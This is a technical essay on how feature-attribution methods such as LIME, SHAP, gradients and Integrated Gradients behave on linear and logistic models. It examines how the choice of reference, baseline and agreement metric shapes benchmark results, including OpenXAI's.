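Two of the candidates have a meaningful total. The contributions add up to 0.9, which is the model's output. The centred contributions add up to −0.1, which is that output minus the 1.0 that the model gives for an average input. The coefficients add up to 1.5, but this total is meaningless because they are in different units. Ranking the loan model's coefficients means comparing logits per thousand of income with logits per missed payment. Letzgus and colleagues want an attribution to have the same unit as the prediction, such as an amount of money for a model that predicts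 prices. Contributions, centred contributions and standardised coefficients all meet that condition.

Centred contributions also do not depend on the choice of zero. In the gender example, if half the people in the data are men, the centred contribution of the man's gender is −5 under either coding. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging such a feature describes a person who is half male and half female, and no such person is in the data. This does not affect the result for a linear model, because comparing the man with each real person and averaging the differences also gives −5.

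A reference that uses means and standard deviations depends partly on the dataset. If the bank opens a branch in a rich town, the average income in its data rises, and the centred contribution of an existing applicant's income falls, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Someone who wants a reference that depends only on the model and the input might reasonably object to this, although plain contributions avoid the problem only by treating zero as special.

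The average isn't the only sensible starting point either. For classifiers, Letzgus and colleagues suggest a root point, an input on the boundary between the two classes, where the model's score is exactly zero. The attributions then add up to the score itself, with no intercept left over. But a linear model has infinitely many root points. The loan applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two missed payments had a logit of −0.4. Changing only her income to 40 would give a logit of 0, and so would changing only her debt to 12. Her whole −0.4 is attributed to income if the first of these root points is the reference, and to debt if the second is. Choosing a root point close to the input narrows the choice, but which points are close again depends on the units.

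### A contribution from what?

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that w_i x_i is the true decomposition because it is the only one that the model itself uses to produce the logit. This is their response to the anticipated objection that their reference is arbitrary, since infinitely many lists of numbers add up to the same logit.

This answer depends on where each feature's zero is set. The loan model could equally well start from the logit of an average applicant and add w_i (x_i − mean) for each feature. This would be the same function with different terms.

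The 2021 study in fact did something like this. Before fitting, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, which means that they subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation. If z_i is the standardised feature, the same function has a coefficient of w_i × standard deviation on z_i, and the product of the two is

(w_i × standard deviation) × (x_i − mean) / standard deviation = w_i (x_i − mean)

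So their "coefficient times value" is the centred contribution in the original units. But they turned each category of a categorical feature into a column of zeros and ones, and they do not describe centring those columns. The reference is therefore mixed, with an applicant's income measured from the average and her type of housing from zero.

Another common preparation, min-max scaling, maps a feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, so contributions are measured relative to the smallest value in the data. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues switched from standardising to min-max scaling, the accuracy of the logistic regressions hardly changed, but LIME's average rank correlation with the reference fell from 0.50 to 0.15. They suggest that attribution methods make hidden assumptions about how the features are distributed. That may explain part of the drop, but the switch also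 changed the reference, so the drop may not be entirely due to LIME.

### Can a coefficient be a local reference?

Akhavan Rahnama objects to OpenXAI's use of coefficients as the reference because they are the same for every input, which in his view makes them a global attribution. To illustrate, he fits a logistic regression to data generated from the rule 2x0 − x1 and draws each benchmark's reference as an arrow on every data point. The OpenXAI arrows are identical at every point, regardless of its distance from the decision boundary. He argues that a local reference needs terms specific to each input, which w_i x_i has. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the coefficient as a common global attribution and w_i x_i as a reasonable local one.

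The best reply is that the coefficient is a correct answer to a local question. An applicant might ask how much her logit would rise if she had one fewer missed payment. That question is about her, although the answer, 0.8, is the same for every applicant. In a neural network the answer would generally vary from person to person, but a linear model has the same sensitivities everywhere, so a method that reported different sensitivities for different applicants would be wrong about it.

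Letzgus and colleagues call a list of coefficients a sensitivity analysis and distinguish it from attribution, in which each score is the sensitivity multiplied by the feature's distance from a reference point. Coefficients are therefore the right reference for a method meant to measure sensitivity, but not for one meant to divide up the applicant's prediction, because they don't show how she ended up with a logit of −0.4.

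Even for sensitivity, a constant reference gives a weak test. A procedure that returns the same list for every input can get a perfect score, as long as the list is right. The evaluation therefore can't show whether a method adapts to the input, which is the main thing one wants from a local method on a nonlinear model.

Contributions do vary with the input, but a feature whose value is zero always gets a contribution of zero, whatever its coefficient. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues support their choice with a logistic regression trained on logical AND, a function that returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fitted model gives both features a coefficient of 0.422. For the input (1, 0), they calculate contributions of 0.422 and 0 and conclude that only the first feature contributes, although both are equally important globally.

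It is odd to say that the second feature contributes nothing here, given that its being 0 is the reason why the AND function returns 0. Across the four possible inputs, each feature averages 0.5, so the centred contributions are 0.211 and −0.211. On this account the first feature counts in favour of a 1 and the second counts against it equally strongly, which is a better description of the situation. (The fitted model, incidentally, gets this input wrong, with a probability of 75% for class 1, but that makes no difference to either calculation.)

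### Deriving both answers

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's work helps to show what the disagreement depends on, because one can derive either quantity by choosing suitable assumptions.

Three standard axioms determine the attributions for a linear model once a baseline b is chosen. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output from the baseline, linearity requires the attributions for a sum of models to be the sum of their separate attributions, and the third axiom gives zero to any feature that never affects the output. A linear model is a sum of one-feature pieces, w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2 and so on, so each piece can be attributed separately and the results added. In the piece w_1 x_1, the other features have no effect and get zero, so by completeness the attribution to x_1 must be the whole change, w_1 (x_1 − b_1). Any method that satisfies the axioms must therefore give w_i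 (x_i − b_i) for each feature of a linear model. This is the contribution if the baseline is zero and the centred contribution if the baseline is the average input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and the rule about features without an effect because they consider both too restrictive. They keep linearity and add a condition that nearly identical models must get nearly identical attributions. They start with models that output 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside it, and the user decides what attribution each feature gets for each box. Many of these models with small boxes, scaled and added together, can approximate any continuous model, so the user's decisions determine the attributions for all continuous models. A feature's attribution is then a weighted sum of the model's outputs across the input space, with weights that the user has chosen for that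 feature.

To recover the coefficient of x_i, they spread a total weight of 2 evenly along the line on which x_i runs from 0 to 1 and all the other features are 0. The model's output on that line is w_i x_i, which averages w_i/2, so multiplying by the total weight of 2 gives w_i. The same framework can produce the contribution, w_i x_i, if one places a weight of 1 on the single point where x_i has its actual value and the other features are 0.

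Taimeskhanov and Garreau picked the weights in order to obtain the coefficient, so the derivation gives little independent reason to prefer it. The weights also yield the coefficient only if the model has no intercept. With an intercept w_0, they add 2w_0 to the attribution of every feature, including features that the model ignores.

The axioms don't provide a neutral argument for contributions either. Completeness requires attributions to add up to a change in the output, which coefficients generally don't, so anyone who accepts it has already ruled them out. An applicant who asks why her score is below average needs numbers that add up to the gap, but one deciding whether to pay off a debt or wait for a missed payment to drop off her record can use the coefficients.

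## What attribution methods return on a linear model

An evaluator who uses a linear model can derive most of the results with simple algebra before running anything. Some attribution methods return the coefficient and others return a contribution, so the choice of reference largely determines which methods will score well. The derivations below use the model f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + c, where c is the intercept.

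### Methods that return the coefficient

The gradient of f with respect to x_i is w_i at every input, because only the term w_i x_i depends on x_i. SmoothGrad averages such gradients, so it also returns w_i, however much noise the user adds. The variant that averages absolute values returns |w_i|. Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication by x_i − b_i also returns w_i, whatever the baseline.

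The result for LIME takes longer to derive because LIME uses only the model's outputs. For continuous features, it can make altered copies of the input by adding random noise. Lundberg and Lee write the fitting of LIME's small linear model as a penalised regression. It minimises the squared errors, weighted by a kernel that favours copies close to the input, plus a penalty on the small model's complexity.

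Without the penalty, LIME recovers the coefficients exactly, as long as there are more copies than features and the copies vary in every direction. The explained model is linear, so a small model with the same coefficients fits every copy with no error, however the errors are weighted. The kernel and the amount of noise therefore don't affect the result.

With a penalty, they start to matter. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and LIME adds noise to each feature independently. The coefficient it returns is then approximately

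w_i × N s_i² / (N s_i² + λ)

where N is the total kernel weight of the copies and s_i is the standard deviation of the noise on feature i. The fraction is always below 1, so the penalty shrinks every coefficient. If all features get the same noise, they all shrink in the same proportion and the ranking survives. But take the three-feature model with coefficients of (2, −1, 0.5) and standard deviations of (0.1, 1, 4), and let the noise on each feature match its standard deviation. With N = 50 and λ = 1, LIME returns about (0.67, −0.98, 0.50) and puts x2 first instead of x1. The copies barely differ in x1, so the penalty outweighs what LIME can learn about it. A narrower kernel makes this worse, because it gives the copies less total weight.

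The result also depends on how the program encodes the features for the small model. If it divides each feature by its standard deviation before fitting, an unpenalised fit returns the standardised coefficient, which in this example puts x3 first. If it sorts the values into bins and replaces each value with an indicator of whether the copy falls in the same bin as the input, the fit returns w_i times the difference between the average of x_i inside the bin and its average outside. This is much closer to a centred contribution than to a coefficient.

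### Methods that return a contribution

Gradient × Input returns the contribution, w_i x_i. Full Integrated Gradients returns w_i (x_i − b_i), which equals the contribution if the baseline b_i is zero.

Suppose SHAP fills in unrevealed features by drawing their values independently from the data. Before SHAP reveals x_i, feature i adds w_i × mean_i to the expected output, and afterwards it adds w_i x_i. The change is w_i (x_i − mean_i) regardless of which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP's average over all orders equals this centred contribution.

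Lundberg and Lee state this result as a corollary. They also give the intercept as the value to which the attributions are added, which is right only if the average prediction equals the intercept. In the three-feature example, the intercept is 0 but the average prediction is 1.0. The centred contributions sum to −0.1, and adding them to 1.0 gives the actual output of 0.9.

Other ways of filling in the unknown features amount to other baselines. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that draws each unknown feature uniformly from its range, which on a linear model is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range as the baseline. The more common marginal variant draws the unknown features together from real rows of data, ignoring the values of the known features. It again gives w_i (x_i − mean_i), because a linear model's average output depends only on the averages of its inputs. A variant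 that respects correlations between features can give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

LIME also belongs to this group when it switches features on and off instead of adding noise. Turning feature i on changes a linear model's output by w_i times the difference between its actual value and its replacement, and an unpenalised fit returns this amount. For text, switching a word off sets its count to zero, so the fit returns w_i x_i. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, is the same regression with no penalty and different sample weights. The sample weights don't affect the result when the fit is perfect, so on a linear model, LIME without its penalty and Kernel SHAP return identical attributions if they use the same replacement values.

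In a linear regression fitted by least squares, permutation importance shuffles feature i, which adds w_i times the difference between two people's values to each prediction error. The errors are uncorrelated with the feature, so the mean squared error rises by 2 w_i² × the feature's variance, which is twice the square of the standardised coefficient. Permutation importance therefore ranks features by the size of their standardised coefficients but loses the signs.

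### The three-feature example again

The input was (0.2, 1.5, 4), and the feature means were (0, 1, 4).

| Method | x1, x2, x3 | Ranked first | Rank correlation with the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients without the multiplication, LIME with noise and no penalty | 2, −1, 0.5 | x1 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients or SHAP with a zero baseline | 0.4, −1.5, 2 | x3 | −1 |
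| Integrated Gradients from the mean, SHAP with independently sampled features | 0.4, −0.5, 0 | x2 | 0.5 |

The correlations compare features by absolute size. Every row is an exact answer to its own question. Integrated Gradients appears in all three rows, so its score depends entirely on two settings that readers of the final ranking may never see.

### When the method explains a probability

The derivations hold for a logistic regression if the methods explain its logit. If they explain the probability instead, most of the rankings stay the same, because the gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every feature. For SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the multiplier is the average of p(1 − p) over the noisy copies and along the path, respectively, and is also the same for every feature.

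The loan applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two missed payments has a 40.1% probability of repaying, compared with 73.1% at a baseline of zero for all three features. Full Integrated Gradients attributes +28.3 percentage points to income, −23.6 to debt and −37.7 to missed payments. These are her three logit contributions (1.2, −1.0 and −1.6), each multiplied by 0.2355.

SHAP has no such common multiplier, because the order in which features are revealed matters on the probability scale. With the same baseline, it gives +22.7, −21.1 and −34.6, which also add up to −33.0. The ranking is the same here, but SHAP can reverse the order of two features whose contributions are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign.

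LIME fits a straight line to the curved probability function, so it returns an average slope for each feature. If the noise added to the input is small, these slopes are close to a multiple of the coefficients. The choice of noisy copies also adds some random error.

### OpenXAI's results

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues compare the attributions from all six local methods with the coefficients of logistic regressions. The HELOC dataset, for instance, contains 23 credit-report features for 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit, and the model predicts whether they will repay within two years. Adult Income has 13 features, and the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The table shows the average rank correlations between the attributions and the coefficients.

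| Dataset | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | LIME | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.390 | 0.384 |
| Adult Income | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.281 | 0.379 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.122 | −0.001 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
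| Synthetic data | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.868 |

As the algebra predicts, the methods that return coefficients score 1, LIME scores close to 1, and the two methods that return contributions score badly on everything except the synthetic data.

Some of the low scores are close to or below what random assignment of importance would give. On HELOC, the share of top features in exactly the right position is 0.049 for Gradient × Input and 0.054 for SHAP, compared with 0.043 for random assignment. On Adult Income, the share with both the right position and the right sign is 0.003 for Gradient × Input and 0.009 for SHAP, well below the 0.037 for random assignment. From these scores alone, a reader might conclude that SHAP is useless even on a linear model.

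The score of Gradient × Input on a logistic regression mostly measures how unequal the feature values are. If all features had the same value, multiplying the coefficients by that value would leave their ranking unchanged. The synthetic features have fairly similar values after rescaling, which probably explains why contributions and coefficients agree so well on that data. The Pima features differ more, and the agreement disappears.

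### The Integrated Gradients setting

Integrated Gradients shares the top score because of the setting multiply_by_inputs = False, which Agarwal and colleagues list in the appendix. This setting omits the final multiplication, so the method returns values proportional to the coefficients.

Agarwal and colleagues run Integrated Gradients through Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. According to Captum's documentation, its *Integrated Gradients* multiplies by the input minus the baseline by default, and the baseline is zero unless the user specifies one. Agarwal and colleagues list no baseline, so with the default setting their Integrated Gradients would have returned w_i x_i times a common factor and ranked the features in the same order as Gradient × Input. Its rank correlation would have fallen from 1 to 0.390 on HELOC and from 1 to −0.047 on Pima.

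The setting is defensible if the aim is to measure sensitivity. But Sundararajan and colleagues defined Integrated Gradients with the multiplication and argued for it on the basis of completeness, which the truncated version lacks. The perfect score is therefore for a version that most people who use Integrated Gradients don't use. Agarwal and colleagues also write that they follow the default settings of the original implementations, so a reader would expect the full version.

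### What the benchmark's SHAP explains

The appendix lists no baseline for SHAP either, only a random seed, the number of samples (500) and the type of model. The SHAP program it names is also from Captum and, according to its documentation, uses a baseline of zero when none is given. The benchmark's SHAP therefore appears to measure contributions from zero instead of from the average, so it should behave much like Gradient × Input, and the rank correlations show that it does.

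The signs provide a further check on which baseline SHAP used. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so w_i x_i always has the same sign as w_i. A centred contribution has the opposite sign whenever the feature is below its average. With a mean baseline, SHAP would therefore often pick the right features but give them the wrong sign. On the five datasets other than HELOC and Adult Income, requiring the sign to match as well changes the share of top features that SHAP gets right by at most 0.001. That fits a zero baseline and would be very unlikely with a mean baseline.

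After rescaling, each feature's lowest value in the data is zero. A SHAP attribution in this benchmark therefore compares a homeowner with an imaginary one who has the lowest recorded value for all 23 features. Haug, Kasneci and colleagues (2021) note that all-zero baselines are common in practice, although the baseline can greatly affect the quality of attributions.

Whether the methods explain the logit or the probability is less well documented. Captum's SHAP explains whatever number the model function returns, and Agarwal and colleagues don't say which output they used for attributions, though they define their perturbation tests in terms of the predicted probability. The output can be inferred from their stability results, which give the logarithm of the average change in an attribution when the input moves slightly. The gradient of the logit is constant in a logistic regression, so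 the average change would be zero and its logarithm undefined. They report 1.25 for the Framingham data, so the gradients must have been those of the probability. Since the benchmark passes the same model to every method, SHAP probably explains the probability too.

That would also explain the small gaps between SHAP and Gradient × Input. On the logit, 500 samples would be more than enough for SHAP's regression to recover w_i x_i exactly. The two methods would then get practically the same score on the synthetic data, where few values are exactly zero, but they get 0.868 and 0.895.

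### Wrong signs for a correct gradient

On HELOC, the plain gradient orders the features perfectly but has a sign agreement of only 0.469, and on Adult Income its sign agreement is 0.138. The algebra rules out these sign scores. LIME scores 0.929 on HELOC and 0.858 on Adult Income, and Agarwal and colleagues report that it has the best sign agreement on average across the datasets. They present this as an example of how the benchmark can reveal the limitations of attribution methods.

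But the gradient of a logistic regression can't have the wrong signs unless the program has altered it. On the other five datasets, it scores 1.000 for signs as well.

A likely explanation is that for HELOC and Adult Income the program computed attributions for the probability of whichever class the model predicted. If the model predicts that an applicant will default, the gradient of the probability of default is −p(1 − p) w_i, and every sign is reversed. The scores fit this explanation quite well. HELOC has roughly equal numbers of both outcomes, and the gradient's score of 0.469 is about half the maximum, which is 0.957 apparently because of how the program averages over lists of different lengths. On Adult Income, where only a minority earn over $50,000, the gradient gets about 15% of the maximum.

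SmoothGrad's sign scores also differ, at 0.274 on HELOC and 0.741 on Adult Income. They may come from taking absolute values, which makes every attribution positive, so the sign is correct only when the coefficient is positive. The appendix lists a setting that turns absolute values off for the gradient but not for SmoothGrad.

This explanation is a reconstruction from published averages, and the code might have failed in some other way. Still, the linear model was useful for detecting errors, a use that Agarwal and colleagues didn't emphasise. Since its correct gradient is known exactly, a score below the maximum means there is a problem in the program or the scoring. Nobody could have concluded that from the same score on a neural network.

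### The noise test

The benchmark also has measures that don't use the coefficients and so might independently confirm the ranking. The main one is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. The evaluator adds a little random noise to the k features that a method ranked highest, holds the others fixed, and records the average absolute change in the predicted probability. A larger change is better. Agarwal and colleagues average the result over all values of k, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

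On a linear model, one can calculate which method wins. Noise with standard deviation σ on feature i changes the output by w_i times the noise, and the average absolute change is about 0.8 σ |w_i|. If several features get independent noise, their effects combine to

0.8 σ × √(sum of w_i² over the chosen features)

For any k, this is largest when the k chosen features are those with the largest absolute coefficients, whatever the feature values are. The same choice is best for probabilities, because a larger move in the logit in either direction always means a larger move in the probability in that direction.

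In the three-feature example with k = 1, the gradient ranks x1 first, and perturbing x1 changes the prediction by 0.16. SHAP with a mean baseline ranks x2 first, for a change of 0.08, and Gradient × Input ranks x3 first, for a change of 0.04. PGI thus favors the same meaning of "important" as the coefficients do. Picard and colleagues' proof about noise in deletion tests describes the same effect.

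The published scores follow the formula closely on four datasets:

| Dataset | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME | Gradient × Input, SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Framingham | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Pima | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Synthetic data | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Within each group, the methods tie to three decimal places. On German Credit, all six methods get 0.026, even though Gradient × Input and SHAP rank the features very differently from the coefficients. That dataset has 60 columns once the program turns its categories into zeros and ones, and the test occasionally flips a category instead of adding noise to it, so the formula applies less exactly. The coefficient methods still do better there on the companion measure, which perturbs the unimportant features (0.035 against 0.040, where lower is better).

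The results on HELOC and Adult Income are again anomalous. On HELOC, SmoothGrad scores 0.177 and the gradient scores 0.131, which is about the same as random assignment, although both methods rank the features identically by absolute size. This would happen if the program chose the "top" features by their signed values, so that a large negative attribution counted as unimportant. A method whose attributions had lost their signs would then do best. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most faithful method overall on these perturbation tests. For logistic regressions, that can't reflect a real difference between SmoothGrad and the gradient, since their attributions are proportional.

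The ranking also depends on the choice to add equal noise to every feature. If the noise on each feature were proportional to its standard deviation, the test would favour standardised coefficients, and x3 would come first in the example. If the evaluator instead replaced one feature at a time with its average, the change would be the absolute value of that feature's centred contribution, and x2 would come first.

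### Sensitivity as a target

There is still a good case for using coefficients. They give the effect of a small change in a feature, which is a precise quantity and, unlike a contribution, does not require choosing a baseline. SHAP's attribution could mislead an applicant deciding whether to pay off some of her debt, because a debt that is exactly average gets a centred contribution of 0 however strongly changes in debt affect the model's output.

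Rescaling also removes the most obvious objection to comparing raw coefficients, which is that their units differ. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, each coefficient is the change in the logit between the feature's lowest and highest values in the data. But this makes the coefficients depend on extreme values. In the loan model, debt has a coefficient of 0.05 per thousand. If debts run from 0 to 100 thousand, the rescaled coefficient is 5 in absolute size. If one applicant owes a million, it becomes 50 without changing the model's predictions, which could move debt from the bottom of the reference ranking to the top.

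If sensitivity is the target, the scores support only modest claims. Algebra guarantees that gradient methods score perfectly on every linear model, so their perfect scores confirm only that the programs work, though the sign results show that this is worth checking. LIME's scores are more informative because LIME has to estimate the coefficients from samples. Its rank correlation of 0.921 on Adult Income shows that it lost some accuracy with the settings Agarwal and colleagues chose.

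The low scores of SHAP and Gradient × Input show that contributions are a poor substitute for sensitivities on these datasets, not that either method described the logistic regression incorrectly. Rank correlation is symmetric, so if Agarwal and colleagues had used w_i x_i as the reference on HELOC, Gradient × Input would have scored 1 and the gradient 0.390.

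## How agreement with the reference is scored

After choosing a reference, the evaluator needs a formula that turns two lists of numbers, the attribution and the reference, into one score. The same attribution can get a perfect score under one formula and a mediocre score under another.

### Comparing the top features

Agarwal and colleagues took six measures from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Krishna and colleagues proposed the measures in that paper for comparing two attribution methods, neither of which had to be right. They first asked practitioners when they considered two explanations to disagree. Practitioners said, for example, that two explanations disagree if they have the same top features in a different order. Agarwal and colleagues used the measures to compare an attribution method with a reference instead.

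Four of the measures look only at the top K features, usually the K with the largest attributions in absolute value. Each counts the features that are in the top K of both lists and meet any extra condition, then divides by K:

- feature agreement = (features in both top Ks) / K
- rank agreement = (features in both top Ks, in the same position) / K
- sign agreement = (features in both top Ks, with the same sign) / K
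- signed-rank agreement = (features in both top Ks, with the same position and sign) / K

Take the three-feature model again, with coefficients of (2, −1, 0.5) as the reference. Gradient × Input returns the contributions, (0.4, −1.5, 2).

| Measure | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
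| Signed-rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The two lists rank the features in opposite orders, but x2 is second in both, so it counts as a match from K = 2 onwards. At K = 3, feature agreement is 1 for any attribution, because every feature is in the top three.

Evaluators often average over several values of K, as in the last column, so the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff. The average gives more weight to higher-ranked features, since they count at more values of K.

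### Comparing all the features

The other two measures from Krishna and colleagues use the whole ranking. Spearman's rank correlation, for n features without ties, is

1 − 6 × (sum of d_i²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between feature i's positions in the two lists. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.

Two further measures use the numbers themselves. If a is the attribution and r the reference,

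cosine similarity = (sum of a_i r_i) / (√(sum of a_i²) × √(sum of r_i²))

Euclidean distance = √(sum of (a_i − r_i)²)

In the example, the rank correlation is −1, the pairwise agreement 0, the cosine similarity 0.57 and the distance 2.25.

Multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number changes their distance from the reference but not their cosine similarity or the rank measures. For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients on the probability scale returned her logit contributions multiplied by 0.2355. Compared with the logit contributions, that attribution has perfect cosine similarity but scores poorly on distance.

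### What random attributions score

Random guessing doesn't always score zero, so a method that scores zero may not be performing at chance. Suppose a method ranks n features at random and picks their signs by coin flip.

| Measure | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | K/n |
| Rank agreement | 1/n |
| Sign agreement | K/2n |
| Signed-rank agreement | 1/2n |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 |
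| Spearman's rank correlation | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 |

Feature agreement is the hardest to interpret, because chance depends on which values of K go into the average. If K runs from 1 to n, random attributions average slightly more than 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues' random baseline gets only 0.149 on HELOC, with 23 features, and 0.188 on Adult Income, with 13. Those figures are about what one would expect if K ran from 1 to a quarter of the features, rounded up. (They come from a version of the results in which the plain gradient has the right signs on both datasets, which supports the suspicion that its bad sign scores came from the program.)

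Pairwise rank agreement can make a match look stronger than it is, because a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. A score of 0.6 is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

If the evaluator drops the signs, cosine similarity is no longer near zero for unrelated lists of scores. Two lists of positive numbers can't have a negative cosine, and two long lists of unrelated numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

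### Choosing the measure can choose the winner

Suppose the reference is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and there are two attributions to score:

| | Attribution | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.90, 0.05, 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 1 |

Attribution A is almost identical to the reference but swaps the top two features. Attribution B has the right order but makes the first feature 18 times as important as the second, when they matter about equally. A scores better on cosine similarity and distance, while B scores better on rank correlation.

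Most people would prefer A, and I think they are right. But a lender who has to tell a refused applicant the single main reason would get the right one from B and not from A. Rank measures don't account for the size of the gap between values, so they treat a swap between 0.50 and 0.49 like a swap between 0.50 and 0.01 if the positions are the same. With dozens of nearly irrelevant features, most of a rank correlation can come from the order of values close to zero.

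The choice of agreement measure also affects studies that use these scores to validate something else. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that shifts each example against its attribution, retrains the model and counts the errors. To show that the test works, they correlated its results with the six agreement measures from Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark. On the Adult data, the correlation was 0.97 with feature agreement and 0.15 with sign agreement, so the evidence for the test depends on which measure is used.

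### Signed or absolute values

The "most important" features could be those with the largest attributions or those with the largest absolute values. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, specifies absolute value. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines the top K as the "most important" features, which could mean either.

The rank correlation between the coefficients and the contributions depends on whether features are ranked by absolute or signed value. In the three-feature example, ranking by absolute value gave a correlation of −1. Ranking by signed value puts x2 last in both lists, because it is the only feature with a negative value. The orders are then (x1, x3, x2) and (x3, x1, x2), and the correlation is 0.5.

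Ranking features by signed attribution puts the strongest evidence against repayment last, as if it were the least important feature, which is rarely what anyone wants. Ranking by absolute value ignores sign, so a method could get every sign wrong and still score 1.

Preparing the inputs differently changes the reference. Rescaling can change the ranks of the coefficients but not their signs, while centring can change both the ranks and the signs of the contributions. The loan applicant's contributions were (1.2, −1.0, −1.6) for income, debt and missed payments. If the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 30 and half a missed payment, her centred contributions are (−0.8, 0.5, −1.2). Her income now counts against her and her debt counts in her favour, because both are below average.

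The attribution and the reference both rank missed payments first, income second and debt third by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. But sign agreement over all three features is 1/3, and the cosine similarity is 0.13. The rank correlation alone would not reveal that the attribution and the reference used different baselines.

### Twenty datasets with contributions as the reference

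In their 2021 study, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used contributions to the logit as the reference and ran LIME and SHAP with 5,000 samples per explanation. They compared the results with the reference by absolute value, at least for the rank correlation.

Their third method was local permutation importance, which replaces the applicant's debt with the debt of every person in the dataset, one at a time, and averages the change in the logit. These are the average scores across the datasets, where higher is better in every row:

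| Explained model | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Spearman | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | Cosine | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.646 |
| Logistic regression | Euclidean similarity | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Naive Bayes | Spearman | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | Cosine | 0.741 | 0.469 | 0.692 |
| Naive Bayes | Euclidean similarity | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0.274 |

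Permutation importance scored highest on rank correlation, and LIME scored highest on cosine and Euclidean similarity. The study swaps the labels of the last two measures in one place, but this doesn't affect the ranking because LIME leads on both. The study gives no scores for random attributions, so it is hard to say how good a cosine of 0.7 is.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that permutation importance did so well, because it isn't designed to divide the prediction into parts that add up. On a linear model, however, it does. Replacing x_i with the values from the other instances changes the logit by w_i (mean_i − x_i) on average, which is the centred contribution with its sign flipped. The study standardised the numerical features, so its reference for those features was also the centred contribution. The flipped sign made no difference because the study compared absolute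 values.

On the five datasets with two classes and only numerical features, permutation importance should have ranked the features almost exactly as the reference did and scored close to 1. Its scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. The experiment must have differed from its description in some way, and until someone finds out how, the gaps between the methods' scores are hard to trust.

### The preprocessing puzzle

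Besides standardising, the study tried min-max scaling and robust scaling, which subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the first and third quartiles. The average rank correlations for logistic regression were:

| Preparation | Reference measures from | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | mean | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Robust scaling | median | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
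| Min-max scaling | minimum | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

Changing the preprocessing changes which method scores best, or by how much. For naive Bayes, the scores of SHAP and permutation importance hardly changed, and LIME's changed much less than for logistic regression. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues left open why preprocessing should matter for only one kind of model.

A naive Bayes term compares how likely a value is in one class and in the other, and shifting or rescaling the feature doesn't change that ratio. The naive Bayes reference therefore doesn't depend on preprocessing, while w_i x_i does. Much of the "preprocessing effect" probably comes from changes in the reference, with the attributions staying the same.

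SHAP's scores fit this explanation well. On the six datasets with only numerical features, its average score is 0.67 when the reference measures from the mean, 0.55 from the minimum and 0.93 from the median. One would expect this pattern if SHAP's baseline was close to the median applicant. The study doesn't report which baseline it used, so this is a guess, but if it is right, SHAP's low score under standardising was largely due to a mismatch between two baselines.

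### Forty datasets

The same four researchers later published a larger version of the study, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023). They kept the 20 classification datasets and added 20 regression datasets, on which they trained linear regressions. They present the comparison as a sanity check, arguing that a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to work on a complicated one. In a summary of the study on his website, Rahnama counts an average rank correlation above 0.7 as faithful.

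| Explained model | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Spearman | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Linear regression | Cosine | 0.050 | 0.075 | −0.342 |
| Linear regression | Euclidean similarity | 0.464 | 0.481 | 0.470 |
| Logistic regression | Spearman | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Logistic regression | Cosine | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
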